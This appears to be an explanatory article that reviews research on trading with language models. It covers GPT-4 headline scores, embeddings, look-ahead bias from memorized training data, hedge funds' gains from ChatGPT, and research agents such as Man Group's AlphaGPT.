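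A December 2023 headline reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of its rival Humana and planned a big stock buyback. A commercial news service rated this as positive for Humana. Buybacks usually count as good news, but Cigna was buying back its own stock, not Humana's. When asked whether the headline was good news for Humana, GPT-4 answered "no", because Humana's shareholders could lose the premium that a buyer would have paid.

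The main strategy uses news released overnight. It buys stocks with good scores and shorts those with bad ones, in equal amounts, at the next market opening, and closes the positions at the end of the day. The version of GPT-4 tested had training data that ended in September 2021, so Lopez-Lira and Tang used only later headlines, 159,137 of them on 4,123 US companies, from October 2021 through May 2024.

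### What the headlines earned

GPT-4's scores closely matched the market's first reaction. Stocks with good overnight news opened 1.27% higher on average, and those with bad news opened 1.79% lower. But traders who wait for the headline can't capture that move, because the opening price already includes it.

The strategy has to profit from the price drift afterwards. Over the rest of the day, it earned an average of 34 basis points before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. The t-statistic over the 32 months is nearly 5, so the result is unlikely to be luck. Short positions supplied 26 of the 34 basis points. Among the smallest companies, stocks with good news beat those with bad news by about 98 basis points the next day, compared with 17 among the rest.

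The drift also depended on the kind of news. Prices adjusted almost at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results, but kept moving in the predicted direction after insiders' share trades, dividend announcements and presentations at healthcare conferences.

Larger models generally did better. GPT-3.5 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, while early models such as GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT had negative ones. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that the ability to read financial news emerges only in complex models. But DistilBART-MNLI, a small model, had a ratio of 1.26, higher than the 0.97 of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3.5 earned 29 basis points a day, not far below GPT-4. Its Sharpe ratio was much lower than GPT-4's partly because it labeled so few headlines as bad that the strategy shorted only about six stocks a day, compared with 20 for GPT-4.

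### The cost at which the profit disappears

The strategy replaces nearly all its positions every day, with a turnover of about 190%. Each basis point of cost per round trip therefore takes 1.9 basis points from the daily return:

$$\text{break-even cost} = \frac{34}{1.9} \approx 18 \text{ basis points per round trip}$$

This agrees with the paper's own simulations, in which the strategy more than doubled its money at a trading cost of 10 basis points and lost money at 20. Cutting turnover to a quarter of the original raised the Sharpe ratio only from 1.29 to 1.34 at a cost of 10 basis points, because the daily return fell almost as much as the costs did.

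Eighteen basis points would be a comfortable margin in large stocks, but much of the return came from small ones. Without the smallest companies and stocks priced at $5 or less, the cumulative gain before costs fell from about 700% to a little over 300%. That is roughly 21 basis points a day, so the break-even cost is about 11 basis points if turnover is the same. These calculations also leave out the fees for borrowing shares to short, and most of the profit came from shorting. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern.

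The margin also shrank every year. The table converts each period's Sharpe ratio into a daily return and a break-even cost, assuming constant volatility and turnover.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Implied return a day | Break-even cost per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 75 basis points | 39 basis points |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 42 | 22 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 27 | 14 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 14 | 7 |

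A trader who paid 10 basis points would have made money in 2023 and lost it in early 2024.

### Turning text into numbers

A researcher can also use the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text, called an embedding, instead of asking the model for a verdict. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A second, simpler model then learns from past returns how to turn the embedding into a forecast. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose a headline's embedding had only two, 0.8 and −0.3, and the second model had learned weights of −0.5% and 0.2%. The forecast would be 0.8 × −0.5% + (−0.3) × 0.2% = −0.46%.

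The second model can learn that stocks sometimes fall after good news. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (Chun He, 2026) reports that stocks in Dow Jones headlines from 2004 to 2025 rose 93 basis points on news of higher earnings, then lost 20 over the next ten days. A strategy that buys on all good news would have held these stocks as they fell.

But the second model needs a lot of data. When Lopez-Lira and Tang trained one on six months of returns at a time, using OpenAI's embeddings, it produced a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 on overnight news, compared with 2.97 for GPT-4's answers. On news released during the trading day, which had about a quarter as many observations, the ratios were further apart, at 1.71 and 2.63.

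Chun He found that a far simpler method also beat embeddings. It sorts headlines into 873 categories, such as analyst downgrades, and uses the average return that followed each category in the past as its forecast. Its Sharpe ratio before costs was 6.35, compared with 4.97 for embeddings from Llama 2. A cruder version, with 38 broad subjects and ten word pairs such as "raise" and "cut", scored 6.36. Adding embeddings to the categories raised the ratio only to about 6.9, so most of the profit came from recognizing the type of event. Villota likewise found that using a language model to classify news by type, size and direction beat a benchmark built on embeddings.

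Trading costs are a problem for these strategies too. They reduce Chun He's ratios to 2.50 for the categories and 1.24 for Llama 2, and both ratios are negative in portfolios that give larger companies more weight.

### A slower strategy with a longer record

*The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to trade once a month. It averages the embeddings of all Reuters news about a company in a month into one list of 4,096 numbers, then removes whatever 132 known characteristics of the company could predict. A company with heavy debts, for example, will always have more news about debt, which doesn't surprise investors. The paper calls the remainder "pure news", and a second model learns from earlier months how to trade on it.

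From 1996 to 2022, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 before costs, compared with 1.1 for the full embeddings and 1.4 for the best of 132 published anomalies. When limited to the larger half of stocks, its ratio was 1.4. The researchers attribute most of that drop to having fewer stocks to spread bets over, since equally large random samples of stocks of all sizes gave about 1.5.

The ratio is high because the risk is low; the return itself is small. Each dollar of long and short positions earned about 4.8% a year, so a fund would need more than six dollars of positions per dollar of capital to earn 30%. Borrowing on that scale made August 2007 so dangerous for quantitative funds. But trading monthly does make costs easier to bear. By the paper's measure of turnover, the strategy trades about $1.50 a month for each dollar of positions, so it breaks even at around 27 basis points per dollar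 traded. The GPT-4 strategy breaks even at 9 basis points, half the cost of a round trip.

This strategy also weakened. Its rolling five-year Sharpe ratio peaked near 4.5, then gradually fell after 2018 to between 2.1 and 2.5 by the end of 2022. Didisheim and colleagues suggest this was because asset managers had begun to use language models after BERT appeared in 2018. But they also write that the strategy does not appear to decay late in the sample. Its cumulative returns did keep rising, but the rolling Sharpe ratio is more sensitive to a decline in performance.

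### Whether adoption caused the decline

The explanation is plausible in both studies, because competition has eroded other signals in the same way and a free chatbot has none of the fixed cost that kept most investors from using satellite data.

The timing fits less well. More than half of the fall in the GPT-4 strategy's ratio came between late 2021 and 2022, before most investors had the tool that supposedly caused it. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Some funds surely used earlier language models, though, and Lopez-Lira and Tang cite research showing that asset managers' use of generative AI rose sharply in 2022.

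The sample is also short. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about $1/\sqrt{\text{years}}$, which is 2 for a single quarter, so the 95% confidence interval for late 2021 runs from about 2.6 to 10.5. A line fitted to the ratios for the four periods, weighted by their length, falls by 1.8 a year with a t-statistic of about 2.2, or 1.4 without the first three months. The decline is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

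Market conditions also changed, with US stocks falling in 2022 and rising in 2023. A strategy that earns most of its money by shorting companies with bad news may do better when investors are nervous. Lopez-Lira and Tang acknowledge that changing conditions could have contributed and call their evidence suggestive.

Longer records suggest a slower decline that began before ChatGPT. Chun He found that all kinds of news signals, including simple categories, generally weakened between 2004 and 2025. From 2023 through 2025, when chatbots were widely used, three daily embedding strategies had Sharpe ratios between 3.7 and 4.2 before costs, only about a fifth below their averages for the whole period. If ChatGPT had caused most of the collapse that Lopez-Lira and Tang measured, these ratios should have fallen much more, although the comparison is imperfect because the strategies cover more headlines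 and trade on a different schedule.

Competition in general therefore seems a better explanation than ChatGPT in particular. A more direct test would be whether initial price reactions to news grew as the later drift shrank, and whether this happened first in the stocks that users of language models trade most.

### When the model has already read the outcome

Lopez-Lira and Tang could use only 32 months of data because they had to avoid look-ahead bias, the use of information that was not yet available on the simulated date. If a researcher asks a model trained in 2024 to score a January 2023 headline about the chipmaker Nvidia, the training text probably includes many articles about how the stock soared that year. The model may rate an ambiguous headline as good news because of what happened later. Restricting the backtest to past data, the usual precaution, doesn't help because the model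 has already been trained on later information.

Embeddings can leak future information in a less obvious way. The numbers for a headline that names a company may partly reflect what the training text said about that company's later success. The second model can then learn to trade on information that no investor could have had at the time.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this might inflate published results. It ran five trading systems from earlier research on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. Each system traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in two half-year periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024, chosen because the market rose by almost the same amount in both (13.8% and 13.4%). Total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the period after the cutoff, and Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

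Two further tests suggest that memory played a part. The researchers asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about prices and market events in 2022 and early 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85% to 93%, depending on the type of question. They also altered the news, prices and indicators that the trading systems received, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. However, a system that always recommends buying would do just as badly on this second test without remembering anything.

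The comparison across the cutoff also has a weakness, because the two periods differ in more than the model's memory of them. If competition from other users of language models had lowered returns by 2024, a model with no memory of either period would show the same drop, and Li and colleagues did not include such a model. Half a year is also very little data for estimating a Sharpe ratio. Their claim that returns collapse to "a statistical zero" goes beyond their figures, since the systems kept between 38% and 49% of their earlier Sharpe ratios.

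Some strategies have done at least as well after the model's training cutoff as before it. Zarattini and Barbon (2025) asked ChatGPT whether recent news supported the price trends of S&P 500 stocks, and used the answers to adjust a momentum strategy. According to Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarized the results, the adjustment raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.57 to 0.69 before the cutoff and from 0.79 to 1.06 after it. A gain of that size would take many years to confirm, but if the model were only recalling its training data, the gain should have been larger before the cutoff.

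### Testing without hindsight

One remedy is to test whether a strategy's trades depend on its inputs. Li and colleagues have the language model write trading rules as computer code instead of making forecasts, then run the rules on altered data and favor those whose trades change in response. Nagel used similar logic when he exposed the 12-month market-timing model with artificial returns. Li and colleagues' system beat nine others on all six assets they tried from July 2024 to June 2025. But six assets over one year are too few to rule out luck, especially since two of them, Bitcoin and Tesla, rose 70% and 58%.

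Researchers can also hide company names so that the model cannot connect a headline to what happened next. But this may remove useful information, such as the company's size, because the same contract matters more to a small supplier than to a large one.

The cleanest way to keep hindsight out of a test is to use a point-in-time model, trained only on text from before the test date. Didisheim and colleagues compared such models with an otherwise identical one trained on text through 2022. The point-in-time models had a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 and the other model had 1.61, so hindsight gave no advantage. But these models are small, and both ratios are far below the main strategy's 3.1. Training on about 140 times as much text raised the ratio from 1.6 to 1.9 for 2014 to 2022. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) also uses the returns of news portfolios to judge such models.

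Chun He argues that a small model is a poor test because it can memorize little compared with larger models. The table compares Sharpe ratios before costs for embeddings from a small model trained only on pre-2000 text and from Llama 2, whose training data ended in September 2022.

| Strategy and period | Pre-2000 model | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, 2004–2025 | 4.50 | 4.97 |
| Monthly, 2004–2025 | 1.38 | 3.62 |
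| Monthly, 2023–2025 | 2.02 | 2.57 |
| Monthly, using only news over three years old, 2004–2025 | 0.21 | 1.96 |
| Monthly, using only news over three years old, 2023–2025 | −0.63 | 0.04 |

The daily signal looks genuine, because a model with no future data in its training set did almost as well. The monthly results are more suspicious. Llama 2's embeddings of three-year-old news predicted returns well for the period covered by the model's training data but not at all after it, and investors are unlikely to still be reacting to news that old.

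Three years of returns are weak evidence on their own, and the pre-2000 model also did worse on old news in those years. Chun He therefore compared daily forecasts from Llama 2 with those from RoBERTa, an older and smaller model. The part of Llama 2's forecasts that came from a company's past coverage had a 1.34% correlation with next-day returns before 2023 and 0.61% afterwards, while RoBERTa's rose from 0.68% to 0.85%. The part that came from new developments showed no such drop. This pattern would be explained if Llama 2 remembered later events from its training data, and Chun He calculates that the effect could be large enough.

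This casts doubt on the ratio of 3.1 that Didisheim and colleagues report, because their model was also trained on text from after many of the headlines. They found that the ratio rose steadily with model size, from 1.5 for BERT to 4.1 for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Larger models are better at interpreting text but also memorize more of it, and the backtest can't separate the two effects. The point-in-time figure of about 1.6 is more reliable, and still slightly better than the best published anomaly.

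None of these studies tests the strongest models of 2026. A new model can be tested only on the few months of returns since it was trained, and each new version needs a new test period. If a model matched the ratio of 1.22 that trading on GPT-4's verdicts produced in early 2024, an investor would need about 2.7 years of returns to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and most funds would have replaced the model by then.

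## Which funds have gained from generative AI

Backtests can show what trading on a language model's forecasts would have earned, but not whether funds that use such models earn more than other funds. ChatGPT is a good test of the premise that alpha lasts through skilled use of technology, because any fund can buy it cheaply. If the tool alone were enough, its users should gain about equally until every fund has it, whereas if skill or other scarce assets matter, some users should gain much more than others from the start.

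*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, Review of Financial Studies, 2025) found that hedge funds whose trades followed ChatGPT's analysis of company news did better after 2022. The gain went mainly to large, old and active firms, especially those that already employed AI specialists. This fits the premise well, though the study's measure of who uses ChatGPT is weaker than its headline result suggests.

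### Inferring use from trades

Few hedge funds disclose what software they use, so Sheng and colleagues inferred it from 13Fs, the quarterly filings in which large investment companies list their US stock holdings. Their sample covers 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 through September 2024.

The researchers had ChatGPT read transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. It answered 14 questions about each call, such as whether the company expected its revenue, employment or capital spending to change over the next quarter. Each answer became a score from −1 (a decrease) to 1 (an increase).

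They then ran two regressions for every hedge fund company in every quarter. One explains the changes in its stock positions with five ordinary variables: each stock's market value, its accounting value relative to that, its profitability, its past return and changes in analysts' recommendations. The other adds the 14 scores. The company's reliance on generative AI is the improvement in fit:

$$\text{reliance} = R^2_{\text{with scores}} - R^2_{\text{without scores}}$$

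If the ordinary variables explain 10% of the variation in a company's trades and adding the scores raises that to 36%, the company's reliance is the difference, 0.26, which is also the sample average.

Adding variables to a regression always raises its R-squared, even if they are useless. To decide which companies really used the tool, the researchers therefore applied an F-test, which compares the improvement with what chance would produce:

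$$F = \frac{\text{reliance}/14}{(1 - R^2_{\text{with scores}})/(n - 20)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of stocks in the regression. For a company with a reliance of 0.26, 200 stocks give an $F$ of about 5.2, far above the roughly 2.2 needed to pass at the 1% level. With 55 stocks, the same reliance gives an $F$ of 1.0, the average for 14 columns of random numbers.

About 3% of companies passed before 2021, when almost none could have been using such a tool. By the end of 2022, 23% passed, but the researchers lower this to 21% to allow for false positives. Their estimate rises to over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024.

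The 2022 figure seems high, since ChatGPT came out only on November 30 of that year. Earlier users would have needed the programming interface through which OpenAI had offered the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March. But a survey that Sheng and colleagues commissioned in 2025 gave similar figures:

| By the end of | Inferred from trades | Reported in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2% | 6% |
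| 2022 | 21% | 21% |
| 2023 | Over 40% | 33% |
| 2024 | Nearly 60% | 63% |

Only 33 of the sample's hedge funds answered the survey, so its 21% represents seven funds, and the exact match for 2022 is partly luck. The rise over time is more convincing than that match.

### The gain after mid-2022

The study uses a difference-in-differences test, which measures how much the gap between heavy and light users changed after ChatGPT's release. Comparing the two groups only after the release would be misleading if the heavy users had always been better investors.

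The test measures the return on each company's reported stocks over the following quarter, adjusted for the market, size, value and momentum. Before July 2022, companies at the upper quartile of reliance trailed those at the lower quartile by about 0.16 percentage points a quarter. Afterwards they led by about 0.65 points. The change is 0.81 points a quarter, or 3.3% a year. With other factor models and controls, it ranges from about 2% to 4% a year.

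Part of that change came from the earlier deficit disappearing. After mid-2022 alone, the lead was 2.0% to 2.4% a year. The estimate has also varied between versions of the paper. It was 1.8% to 3.5% in a conference abstract, *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), and 3% to 5% in a seminar abstract by Sheng of the same title.

For many companies the gain probably meant a smaller shortfall. Over the whole sample, the average portfolio had an alpha of −1.6% a quarter.

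### Who gained

The table shows how much annual returns rose, before adjusting for risk, with the same increase in reliance on generative AI at different kinds of hedge fund company. The figures are the study's quarterly estimates converted to annual ones.

| Companies sorted by | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Age | 0.7% | 7.3% |
| Turnover | 1.0% | 3.9% |

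None of the gains in the lowest fifths is statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between old and young companies is highly significant, but the differences by size and turnover are only marginally significant.

Investment companies that don't run hedge funds, such as mutual fund managers, showed no significant improvement in alpha, and their raw returns fell slightly. Sheng and colleagues suggest that hedge funds gained more because they have better data and fewer restrictions. But among the fifth of non-hedge-fund companies that traded most actively, alpha rose by about 2.6% a year, not far below the hedge funds' 3.3%, although raw returns did not improve. Frequent trading may matter more than being a hedge fund.

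The strongest evidence for the skill premise comes from hiring. The researchers used job postings to identify hedge fund companies that had sought AI specialists before ChatGPT's release. At those companies, a rise of one standard deviation in reliance on generative AI was associated with a gain of 1.32% a quarter, compared with 0.25% at other companies. Because the hiring came before the returns, this evidence avoids the circular reasoning about Medallion's staff.

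As with the mutual fund companies that hired AI specialists, these companies may simply have been better investors. This test partly rules that out by comparing heavy and light users within the group that hired specialists, which cancels out any advantage the group shares. But it can't show that the specialists caused the larger gain. Something else about these companies, such as managers more willing to act on a model's output, could have made ChatGPT more useful.

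The gains also depended on the kind of information. Scores about a company's performance and its policies, such as hiring and investment, were associated with higher raw and risk-adjusted returns. Scores about the economy and the company's industry were associated only with higher risk-adjusted returns. This makes sense because a fund can learn about the economy from many sources, but it needs a machine to read thousands of earnings calls every quarter.

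### Trades that agree with the model

Sheng and colleagues also compared individual trades. They counted ChatGPT's scores as advice to buy if adding them to the regression raised the predicted change in a position, and as advice to sell if adding them lowered it. Trades that followed this advice earned an average of 2.57% a quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that went against it.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks. The "advice" comes from a regression fitted to the company's own trades, not from ChatGPT's opinion of the stock. If a company usually buys stocks with poor scores, another such purchase counts as agreement. The averages also cover 2016 through 2024, so most of the trades predate ChatGPT. Each trade is weighted by the percentage change in the position, so a few huge purchases can dominate the averages, and the medians were only 0.35% and 0.04%.

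After mid-2022, companies at the upper quartile of reliance improved by about 2.3 points a quarter more than those at the lower quartile on trades that followed the advice, but there was no detectable difference on trades that went against it. One would expect this if the scores had begun to influence the better trades.

### How much the measure can bear

Goyal (2025), a conference response also titled *Generative AI and Asset Management*, accepts the paper's central result but criticizes how it measures reliance on ChatGPT. Because R-squared always rises when variables are added, every hedge fund appears to rely on ChatGPT to some degree, even in 2016. The measure also ignores direction, so a fund that sold everything ChatGPT rated favorably would count as a heavy user.

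The example with 55 stocks shows how serious the first problem could be. A company that holds few stocks gets a high reliance score by chance, and the study does not control for the number of stocks. If concentrated portfolios did well after mid-2022 for a reason unrelated to ChatGPT, the test would still show a gain from using it.

The study's own survey also suggests that its reliance measure mostly reflects something other than the use of generative AI. Funds that said they had adopted the technology scored only 0.034 to 0.045 higher on reliance than the others, after controls. The headline figure of 2% to 4% is based on the difference between the upper and lower quartiles, which is 0.321, or seven to nine times as large. Taken literally, these figures imply that adoption raised alpha by only 0.2% to 0.5% a year. That is probably too low, because noise in the measure would hide part of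 the real effect, but the headline figure is still a poor estimate of what a fund gains by starting to use ChatGPT.

A further test partly answers this. Early adopters here are companies that passed the F-test in the first half of 2022, had not passed it through 2021 and were in the top fifth by reliance. Their alpha rose by 6% to 8% a year relative to other companies, though their raw returns did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Chance is a much less likely explanation because these companies passed the F-test. But GPT-3.5 became available only in mid-March, so some of them may have been doing something else that resembled using it.

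Several other checks support the result:

- Sheng and colleagues added counts of positive and negative words to the ordinary variables, and the gain remained, so older text software does not explain it.
- Adding companies' annual and quarterly reports, with or without Wall Street Journal articles, gave similar results.
- The version of GPT-3.5 they used knew nothing after September 2021, so hindsight cannot have improved its scores for the period after mid-2022.

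Starting the sample in October 2021, to keep hindsight out of the baseline too, raised the estimated gain to between 5% and 8% a year. But the heavy users had done unusually badly in the nine months before July 2022, so some of the later gain may have been a rebound.

The researchers also checked whether the gain shrank in quarters with more ChatGPT outages. It shrank when measured by raw returns or by alpha relative to the market alone, but not when measured by alpha from models with more factors. About 80% of the funds they surveyed said outages had no noticeable effect on their work, so the test was unlikely to be decisive.

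The 13F filings omit short positions, anything a fund buys and sells within a quarter, and fees, and no check can recover this information. The GPT-4 headline strategy made most of its money from short positions that it closed the same day, none of which would appear in a 13F. A fund's clients could therefore have earned more or less than its reported stocks suggest.

### What managers say they do

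Industry surveys suggest that few managers let generative AI choose investments. In 2025, the Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body for hedge funds and similar firms, surveyed 150 managers with about $788 billion in assets. According to AIMA's *Charting the course*, 95% used generative AI in their work.

AIMA's press release, *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’* (2025), describes this as a rise from 86% in 2023. But Hedgeweek reported the earlier figure as the share of managers that let staff use such tools, so the two numbers measure different things.

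Far fewer managers used generative AI in investing. In 2025, half of the managers did not use it to make investment decisions, and 46% used it to improve research, up from 35% in 2023. The remaining 4% used it mainly to select stocks or test an investment idea. In response to a separate question, 3% said they used it to optimize portfolios. The most common uses were general research, summarizing documents and similar office work.

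Sheng and colleagues' survey found more use in investing. Among the adopters, 91% used the tools to process text and data, and 65% used them to improve investment decisions or strategies, a broad category that includes screening stocks and generating ideas. Just over half said the tools had a moderate or significant influence on their decisions. The respondents were mostly large, with 51% managing over $10 billion, which may explain the difference.

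AIMA's results also differ by size, with larger managers more likely to have trained their staff, built their own tools and hired specialists. Smaller managers were about six times as likely to have no restrictions on use, so they did not lack access. In Sheng and colleagues' survey, over 70% of funds said it was at least moderately challenging to fit the tools into their work, and a similar share said the same of a lack of in-house expertise. Both results fit the finding that large firms gained most, even though small firms could buy the same tool.

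Quantitative managers were among the most skeptical. They told AIMA that language models were too unreliable for data analysis because they predict likely words instead of calculating. This objection is much weaker now that models can write and run programs that do the calculation. AIMA's 2025 report already described CFM, an $18 billion quantitative firm, working on agents that did this.

More recent surveys suggest that more managers use AI, but still mostly as an assistant. In an early 2026 survey by the consultancy Mercer, described in InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI*, 55% of 131 managers had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy. Most used it to automate work or as a "co-pilot." Morningstar's *AI in Active Fund Management* (2026) likewise found that only a small group of technologically advanced managers used AI to make investment decisions.

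These surveys cannot show which managers profit from AI. In *EFAMA survey*, Knab describes a survey of 125 European asset managers in which 64% had AI in live use, but only 21.5% measured its return on investment. Managers also have a reason to sound enthusiastic, since 60% of the 18 institutional investors AIMA polled said they would be more likely to invest with a firm that spends a meaningful part of its budget on generative AI.

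### Why AI-driven funds showed no such gain

The gain seems to contradict the finding that AI-driven hedge funds lost their advantage after 2017, but the two studies examined quite different things.

| | Chen and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Machine learning that predicts prices or generates trades | ChatGPT's reading of earnings calls |
| Evidence of use | The fund's description of its strategy | A match between trades and ChatGPT's scores |
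| Main strategy | Macro | Picking US stocks |
| Returns | Reported by the funds | Calculated from quarterly stock holdings |
| Advantage | About 6% a year before 2017, none detectable afterwards | 2% to 4% a year after mid-2022 |

The definitions barely overlap. Chen and colleagues' comparison group would include a stock picker who uses ChatGPT to summarize earnings calls. Any resulting gain would have narrowed the AI-driven funds' measured lead, as would gains from undisclosed machine learning in the comparison group.

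That effect is probably small. If half of the comparison funds earned an extra 2% to 4% a year in 2023 and 2024, the AI-driven funds' average lead over the eight years from 2017 through 2024 would fall by 0.25% to 0.5% a year, far less than the 6% that disappeared.

Differences in strategy probably matter more. Earnings calls are full of details about individual companies, which help a stock picker but are of little use to a fund that trades currencies and bonds. Scores about the economy were also the least reliable source of gains in Sheng and colleagues' results. A macro fund with excellent models could still gain little from using ChatGPT to analyze earnings calls.

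The two tools were also at different stages of adoption. Machine learning had been spreading among hedge funds for years when its advantage disappeared, whereas Sheng and colleagues observed only the first nine quarters after mid-2022. The AI-driven funds' early lead was larger than that of ChatGPT's heavy users and lasted much longer than nine quarters before it faded. The ChatGPT users' lead could still fade in the same way.

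The information advantage was already showing signs of shrinking. In 2022, stocks held more by heavy users had wider bid-ask spreads, especially on earnings announcement days, which suggests that market makers expected to trade with better-informed investors. By 2024, when most hedge funds seemed to be using the tools, the extra widening on announcement days had disappeared. After mid-2022, these stocks also moved more on the announcement itself and drifted less over the next 60 trading days, which left less profit for anyone who read the transcript later. The study reports only an average gain for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the funds' returns were shrinking too.

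## Whether AI can replace the skilled user

The hedge funds that gained most from ChatGPT were large, old firms, especially those that already employed AI specialists, so the tool seems to have needed skilled users. Earlier tools needed them too. A spreadsheet calculates whatever formula an analyst types in, and a microwave link carries prices to a strategy that a person designed. An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task in many steps. It could write the formula, test it and place the trade. If agents can do this well, the fourth premise, that AI resembles earlier tools, is doubtful.

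How much skill AI replaces depends on the job a fund gives it.

| Role of AI | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Summarizes documents, writes code, answers questions | Form hypotheses, judge results, choose trades |
| Researcher | Proposes a signal, codes it and backtests it | Set the rules, reject bad signals, decide how much to risk |
| Autonomous investor | Also chooses the trades and their size | Supply the money and set limits |

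Most managers in the AIMA and Mercer surveys used AI as an assistant, which can save a lot of staff time without replacing anyone's judgment about what to buy.

### If anyone could buy skill

The hypothetical signal from the discussion of signal decay earns 10% on the first dollar and one percentage point less for every billion dollars invested, with running costs of 2%. A firm that had the signal to itself made $160 million a year. Suppose it was the only firm with the signal because its researchers were better than anyone else's.

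Now suppose an AI company sells an agent that finds the same signal for $20 million a year. Firms buy the agent as long as their profit covers its price, so four of them end up sharing the signal. Each makes $25.6 million before paying for the agent and $5.6 million afterwards. If the price drops to $2 million, 16 firms share the signal and each keeps about $0.2 million.

The original firm's researchers are as good as ever, but their skill is no longer scarce. The third premise could therefore be right about the past and still fail to predict who will earn alpha with AI.

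This assumes that every agent finds the same signals. If agents at different firms find different ones, each firm keeps more of its profit. It also assumes that the agents match the best researchers. Agents that only match an average researcher would wipe out the profit on ordinary signals, but the best teams could still find signals the agents miss.

### Analysts and machines together

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that people and machines complement each other. The researchers trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic data, and it forecast stocks better than most human analysts. The AI had the advantage when the information was clear but there was a lot of it. People did better when the forecast required institutional knowledge, for example about companies in financial distress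 or with many intangible assets, such as patents.

The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the machine's inputs. The combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and, in most years, the machine alone, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). It also made far fewer extreme errors. A model no better than a typical analyst would beat about 50% of forecasts, so its lead over the analysts is modest.

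The human contribution to this combination was a set of forecasts that brokers' analysts send to clients. Nobody supervised the machine or corrected its mistakes. The result shows that analysts had information that the machine lacked, but a fund could buy their forecasts as data without employing any analysts.

The human advantage may also have shrunk since Cao and colleagues circulated an early version of their paper in May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Current models are much better at reading about a company's patents or debts. But analysts also caught up with the machine once alternative data became available, provided their employers had built AI capabilities.

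### Ten months of Spanish stocks

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested more directly whether a language model needs a person. At the start of each month from April 2025 through January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index. Each simulated portfolio bought the five stocks with the highest scores and shorted the five with the lowest. The models made their forecasts before the returns existed, so look-ahead bias could not have improved the results.

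The researchers prompted the model in three ways. The first was a plain question that left the method to the model. The second was a structured prompt that specified a formula, with fixed weights for measures such as price relative to earnings, revenue growth, momentum and recent news. In the third, a person also checked each score and told the model to fix its mistakes. The table shows the average monthly return above the index.

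| Model | Plain question | Formula | Formula and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Average | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that language models can beat the market but need substantial human oversight. Their figures support the value of the formula better than that of the oversight. The formula added 1.9 percentage points a month, and a person had to write it only once. A spreadsheet with correct data could calculate most of it, so a fair test of the models would compare them with that spreadsheet. The formula also includes value and momentum, well-known factors whose effect remains after subtracting the index's return, so the 2.24% may contain little alpha.

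Human review added another 0.8 points. If the portfolios with and without review had a correlation of 0.8, that difference would have a t-statistic of only about 0.9 after ten months. With review, the models classified 57.1% of stocks correctly, down from 57.9% without it. Some reviews also continued after the first trading day of the month, when the portfolios were supposed to start. Reviewers were allowed to use only earlier information, but those who had seen a few days of prices might have found them hard to ignore.

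The errors that reviewers looked for were mostly basic. One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, for the Spanish travel technology firm Amadeus. Others treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, or reported a weighted score of 0.71 when the right answer was 0.56. A careful clerk or a program that checks arithmetic and sources could catch these. The models still made such errors at the end of the ten months, but fewer of them. If catching these errors is what people contribute, they will probably not be needed for it much longer.

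### Agents that do research

Man Group, a hedge fund firm that manages $214 billion, already uses AI as a researcher. In July 2025 its quantitative stock unit, Man Numeric, revealed a system called AlphaGPT (Bloomberg Law, *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals*, 2025). The system looks through data for an idea, writes the code for a trading signal and runs the backtest before any person sees the result. By then the firm had approved several dozen of AlphaGPT's signals for live trading, according to Hedgeweek.

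Man Group sees speed and scale as AlphaGPT's advantage. AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT* reports that the system can produce workable ideas in minutes instead of days. Portfolio manager Ziang Fang told AI Street that when Man Numeric had it redo research on datasets that people had already studied, it was much faster and found ideas they had missed. Fang thinks a colleague probably could not tell whether a person or AlphaGPT had produced a given signal.

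AlphaGPT has to state a hypothesis and an economic reason for it before the backtest, and it may not reverse a signal afterward. Staff still review every step, developers read the code line by line, and an investment committee decides whether to trade. Fang says models cannot yet fully replace people in research that needs market understanding and intuition.

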